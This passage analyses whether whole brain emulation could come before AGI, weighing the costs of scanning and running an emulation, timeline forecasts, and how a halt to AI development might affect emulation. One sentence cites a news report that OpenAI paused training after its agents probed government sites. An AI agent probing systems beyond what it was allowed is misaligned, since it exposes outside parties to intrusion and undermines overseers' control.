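Speeding up emulation now would also speed up neuroscience, the research most likely to help neuromorphic AI, because the main shortage seems to be data on living brains. But waiting carries a risk too, because with prices halving every two and a half years, a year's delay lets the first project run about 32% more copies. That would hardly matter to a project that could afford only one emulation, or to one that could already afford a million. It could matter more in between, where a few more years might turn a small research group into a workforce larger than a rival's. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends largely on what people do with the extra year.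 If they use it to make computers much harder to break into, they will probably be safer, even with the additional copies, than if they hadn't waited.

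## Whether emulations can still come before AI

Another year's wait for emulation hardly matters if AI will arrive decades earlier anyway, and most people who have compared the dates think it will. One view in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, is that emulations will probably come in the distant future or after AGI, if at all. Testing this requires knowing how much of a brain anyone can emulate today and how soon AI might match people.

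### What researchers have built so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent review of the field. It keeps Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation, and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it didn't. The report calls a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

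Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that any emulation must include a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some cells other than neurons, chemical systems such as hormones, and wiring that changes with experience. He says no existing model of any animal has all of these.

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for about ten individuals of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, has a simulated body and can crawl, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn. The main shortage is data on what the neurons do. The best recordings capture about half of them for a few minutes in a worm held still, and less than a third in a worm free to crawl. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second, and no current software can follow the shapes its body makes. Critics often ask why anyone should expect a digital human when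 there is no convincing digital worm. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than larger ones. This is a fair explanation of the delay, but nobody has yet shown the whole method working on any animal.

In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model that used the wiring of the fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. When the group fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

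Eon Systems' claim in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly went far beyond this, and Mineault and other neuroscientists disputed it. There will probably be more such disputes because the field has no standard test, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They want to test whether a model predicts neural activity, how it behaves in a body, and how it responds when researchers switch particular neurons on or off. A virtual fly that walked realistically would meet only part of that standard.

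The best data may soon come from larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. With both kinds of data from one animal, modellers can check whether the wiring explains the neural activity. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and people were still correcting the tracing when Schons wrote.

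Progress on mammals is much more limited. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, using 14,000 AI chips. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. The simulation took about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time, or 1/120 of normal speed. It shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but not that they can reproduce a person.

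Zanichelli and colleagues think that mapping the brain's wiring and recording its activity will continue to progress at different rates. A dead brain keeps still, so researchers can spend years scanning it with as many microscopes as they can afford, but they have to record activity in a living animal. Microscopes can now record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. For mammals, researchers will therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Schons calls this approach speculative, and every predicted date for a human emulation depends on it.

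### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer, the human 20 to 50 years longer, and costs could easily be ten times higher. His range for a human emulation therefore extends to near the end of the century.

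Such forecasts can change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons and reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Another is expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell brain tissue with a gel until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, has also found a way to colour neurons differently so that they are easier to tell apart.

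Mapping a human brain would still require enormous improvements. At the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on the human sample, correcting the map of a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. An eightyfold reduction would leave 3.75 billion hours, or a year's work for nearly two million people. The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals, but it would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost about $1 billion. At the average rate of decline since 1986, that would take around seventy years. Schons's date therefore depends on the recent breakthroughs starting a much faster trend, which is plausible but far from certain.

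Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories and personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. Salamon and Shulman wanted to choose trustworthy people and test their copies, but a composite emulation would have no single original to vet. It might also lack an engineer's training, so it would have to learn engineering before anyone would want a thousand copies of it. Emulating a particular person would be a further step, for which Schons gives no date.

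The Allen Institute also expects a human emulation in a few decades and describes it as inevitable. One of its scientists helped write the 2025 report, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

### How soon AI might match people

AI has progressed much faster than brain emulation. METR, an organisation that measures AI capability, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's current tasks can measure. These are mostly software tasks with clear goals, so AI may be further from matching people at other work, but no brain emulation can do any human work.

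Forecasts for AI still differ by decades. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the same year, the expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. In the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten.

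| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (a target) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| djbinder | AGI | Probably 2031 to 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Schons | Fly or larval fish emulation | 2029 to 2034 |
| Schons | Mouse emulation | 2030s, or ten years later |
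| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Emulation could still come first, but only if the slowest of these AI forecasts and the most optimistic emulation forecast are both right. The institute's experts gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Taken literally, their answers put half of that probability before 2050, which gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then. If human emulation had an independent 10% chance of arriving by the same date, there would be about a 6% chance of having emulation but not AGI in 2050.

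The true chance is probably lower, because the two forecasts use very different standards. The experts were asked about AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could overtake people at most work well before that, and Schons's generic emulation might not be able to do a job. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Someone who gives those experts a lot of weight can reasonably think that either technology could come first, but not that emulation is more likely to.

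### What the first emulations would cost

The memo's author argues that emulations would hardly affect the AI transition even if they arrived in time, because they would be slow and extremely expensive. The author used Claude extensively for the writing and rough calculations, and nobody has peer reviewed the memo. Many of its inputs come from the 2025 report, which is often why the two agree. Still, readers can check the memo's steps, and its estimates of what using an emulation would involve are the most detailed available.

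The cost of the scan depends mainly on the microscope. Scanning a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take some 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. The best current form of expansion microscopy is slower, at about 900,000 microscope-years. But microscopes that collect images 56 times faster already exist, and if they worked on tissue prepared for expansion microscopy, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion.

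Nobody has yet combined the faster microscopes with the necessary resolution, so the lower figure is for equipment that still has to be developed. It also covers only one round of staining. Each round shows the location of four to six kinds of molecule, and several rounds can show up to about 20. Four rounds would raise the cost to around $16 billion. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, more than this method can currently provide.

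Researchers would also have to learn how neurons change with experience. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then examine them. This might cost $100 million for a million measurements, or $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need, since nobody has worked out the complete rules for even one type of neuron. The author thinks this would mostly be a one-time cost, because people differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes.

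Running the emulation would also take a lot of hardware. A simple program that updated all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second would need about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the arithmetic alone, and more to move the data. Most of these updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second and a program can skip inactive synapses. But it would still have to keep every synapse in memory, which would take about 3.5 petabytes, or around 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

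The central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that the program can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, and the lowest estimate of 10,000 assumes even more deletion. Nobody has tested this on a realistic brain model, so a higher estimate is safer. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, with a full range of $20,000 to $80,000.

Those 20,000 chips could run the emulation at up to about five times human speed. The program updates the neurons every 100 microseconds of brain time, so each update must finish within 100 microseconds at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. Each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds for the arithmetic in each update, so running at ten times human speed would require more chips. At a hundred times, each update would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long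 a message takes to travel between two chips and back.

### What this does to the older picture

These figures rule out the fast emulation economy that Hanson and Shulman described, at least on current computers. The memo uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalent chips worldwide at the end of 2026. If all of them ran emulations, there would be 2,000 emulated people. A thousand copies of one engineer would take half of these chips and cost about $350 billion a year. At human speed, each hour of her work would cost about 200 times what a senior professional earns per hour. Running her at five times human speed would reduce the ratio to about 40.

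A six-month lead would also give the leader a much smaller advantage. Running one emulation for those six months would cost about $175 million and produce between six months and two and a half years of one person's thinking. It would be impossible to get 1,000 years of research out of a one-year lead, as in Salamon's scenario.

These figures are for 2026 computers, but the memo's timeline puts human emulation much later unless AI helps to build it. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, an hour that costs $40,000 now would cost about $90 in 2048. Emulations would then be cheaper than many professionals, and a rich government could afford many of them. AI would benefit from the same cheap computers, so emulations would probably still lose to it in the market. The cost argument is therefore strongest if emulations arrive soon, or if AI exists to compete with them.

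The speed limit might last longer than the high price, because messages between chips can't travel faster than light. But a project willing to pay for more chips could give each one fewer neurons to update, which might allow speeds somewhat above ten times human. A cleverer program might also avoid making every chip wait for all the others at each step, because signals cross a real brain slowly. By Sandberg and Bostrom's reasoning about distance, computers within 300 metres of each other could run an emulation 1,000 times faster than a biological brain. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and the fastest attempt at human scale so far ran 600 times slower than the memo's upper limit.

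### Cheaper emulations and larger budgets

Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation, could cut the cost much sooner. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second might be enough to do what the brain does. About fifteen H100 chips could do that for roughly $30 an hour. If the distilled version of an emulated engineer were as good as the original emulation, it would cost much less than a human engineer.

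According to the memo, distillation could probably capture the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but it is much less clear that it could capture how her beliefs and memories would develop over months or years. The training data for that might have to come from running the full emulation for just as long. A year at human speed would cost about $350 million, which is less than a tenth of the cost of the optimised scan, and a project would pay it only once, so the expense need not be prohibitive. Time is a bigger problem, because collecting ten years of experience would take two years even at five times human speed.

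Fidelity is the hardest part. A network that learned only to match the emulation's behaviour would be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, and it could fail in unfamiliar situations. That may not matter to an employer who only needs bridges designed, but it removes much of the reason to prefer a copied person to an ordinary AI. Training the network could also be cruel, because an emulated person might have to live for years in a computer as a source of training data.

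Larger budgets could bring emulation sooner. At the field's current level of funding, $1 billion would cover ten to fifty years. AI companies and their suppliers spend hundreds of billions, and according to the memo, sums like that would meaningfully shorten the timeline. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal for such an effort. The dialogue's organiser thought the proposal would be "huge if true", and participants discussed whether the need to label neurons with barcodes would delay it. E11 Bio's work suggests that this obstacle is shrinking.

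But such a small field can't spend $1 billion well in a year or two, because training people and building laboratories takes time. The author expects more money to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up emulation research as much as people hope, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve slow chemistry. An enormous programme that began now might plausibly deliver a human emulation in the late 2030s instead of the late 2040s. That would be before AI arrives in the slow forecasts but not in the fast ones, and investors who believe the fast forecasts have little reason to fund it.

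### Emulation with the help of AI

Human-level AI could shorten the work a great deal, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to absorb chemicals. The memo estimates how long each stage would take with that help:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons change with experience | 3 to 12 months |
| Scanning and emulating at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

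The stages have to happen mostly in that order, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months might just be possible if almost everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but that over a year is more realistic. The memo's summary instead mentions several years. A careful project that also tested monkeys and watched for slow changes in personality could easily take that long.

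AI would keep improving in the meantime unless somebody stopped it at about the level where it could help build emulations.

### A halt to AI that leaves emulation legal

According to the memo, a global halt to AI development is the most favourable case for emulation. Governments would agree that more advanced AI was too dangerous and would use the delay to create emulated people who could think about the problem. The memo puts the combined chance of the necessary conditions at only 1%, based on a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that the world could then agree on a halt.

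Events in 2026 made a slowdown easier to imagine. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. The same month the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. But President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Emulation would need every major developer to stop for at least a year, and none of these steps comes close to that, since a pause at one company gives its competitors time to catch up.

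Even if there were such a halt, earlier spending on emulation might make little difference to it. The memo assumes that the halt has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, and that emulations take T months to build. If research before the halt shortened the work by Δ months, it would matter only if the halt collapsed during those last Δ months. The chance of that is approximately

h × Δ × exp(−hT).

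The last factor, exp(−hT), is the chance that the halt survives the T months of building. The author takes T to be 12 and estimates that $100 million of research would save about 0.3 months. If AGI is five years away, for example, the whole field's work before then might save one month, and $100 million would pay for about 30% of it. The table applies the formula to halts of different expected lengths:

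| Expected length of the halt | Chance that it outlasts a 12-month build | Extra chance from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 percentage points |

The benefit is greatest when the expected length of the halt equals the time needed to build emulations. A shorter halt will probably collapse too soon regardless of earlier work, and a longer one will probably leave enough time anyway. The maximum benefit is Δ/(2.718 × T), or about 0.9 percentage points. Since the halt is unlikely to be the ideal length, the author uses 0.3 percentage points instead. The author then multiplies this by the 1% chance of the whole scenario and by the ten percentage points by which having emulations in time is assumed to reduce existential risk. This gives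 the benefit of 0.0003 percentage points mentioned earlier.

The calculation is a good reason not to expect much from another $100 million of research now, but a halt could still put emulations first. In the middle column, a halt that everyone expected to last five years has an 82% chance of outlasting the build, with or without the earlier research. People who want emulations first might therefore do better to work on making a halt possible and durable.

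The 12-month figure also assumes that the builders already have human-level AI. If governments stopped AI at an earlier, safer stage, emulation might take another twenty years, and a halt with an expected length of five years would have only about a 2% chance of lasting long enough. Earlier research could then be worth more, since saving one year out of twenty would raise the chance that a halt lasts long enough by up to 1.8 percentage points. But research during a long halt could also reveal how brains learn, and critical work such as *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that this would help anyone who wanted to break the halt.

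For emulations to come first, governments would have to choose between a halt in AI development at a safer level, which might need to last decades, and a halt at a more dangerous level, which might need to last only a year or two. During the shorter halt, they would rely on an AI powerful enough to solve much of neuroscience and trust one another not to use it for anything else.

### Whether a halt would start a race

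A halt to AI development could itself start a race to build emulations, because they would be the only legal way to get more capable machine workers. AI companies would have investors who wanted a return and thousands of skilled engineers with little to do. Emulation research could get the money it lacks today within months. A hardware overhang could appear just as quickly, because companies would no longer need all their computers for training AI.

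Commercial competition might stay weak at first. A halt would probably stop people from developing better AI but let them keep using the AI they had, so an emulated worker at $40,000 an hour would have to compete with existing AI as well as with people. Governments would have stronger reasons to race. They might hope that emulated researchers could do something existing AI could not, or fear that a rival had the same hope. The high cost would limit each government to a small number of emulations in the first years, but computers could become hundreds of times cheaper during a twenty-year halt.

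Allowing emulations would also make the halt harder to enforce. Inspectors could find a building with 20,000 AI chips, but from outside they couldn't tell whether the chips were running an emulation or training a forbidden AI. A country could cheat by calling its AI laboratory an emulation project. Since the scan would be hard to hide, a treaty could allow emulation only in a single international project with inspectors in the building. This would remove much of the reason to race, though the powers would have to share the scans and the results.

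Even a single project with no rivals would be under pressure to finish before the halt ended. If the halt were expected to last a year, spending two more months testing emulated monkeys would carry about a 15% chance that the halt collapsed before the tests were finished, so the project's leaders might well skip those tests.
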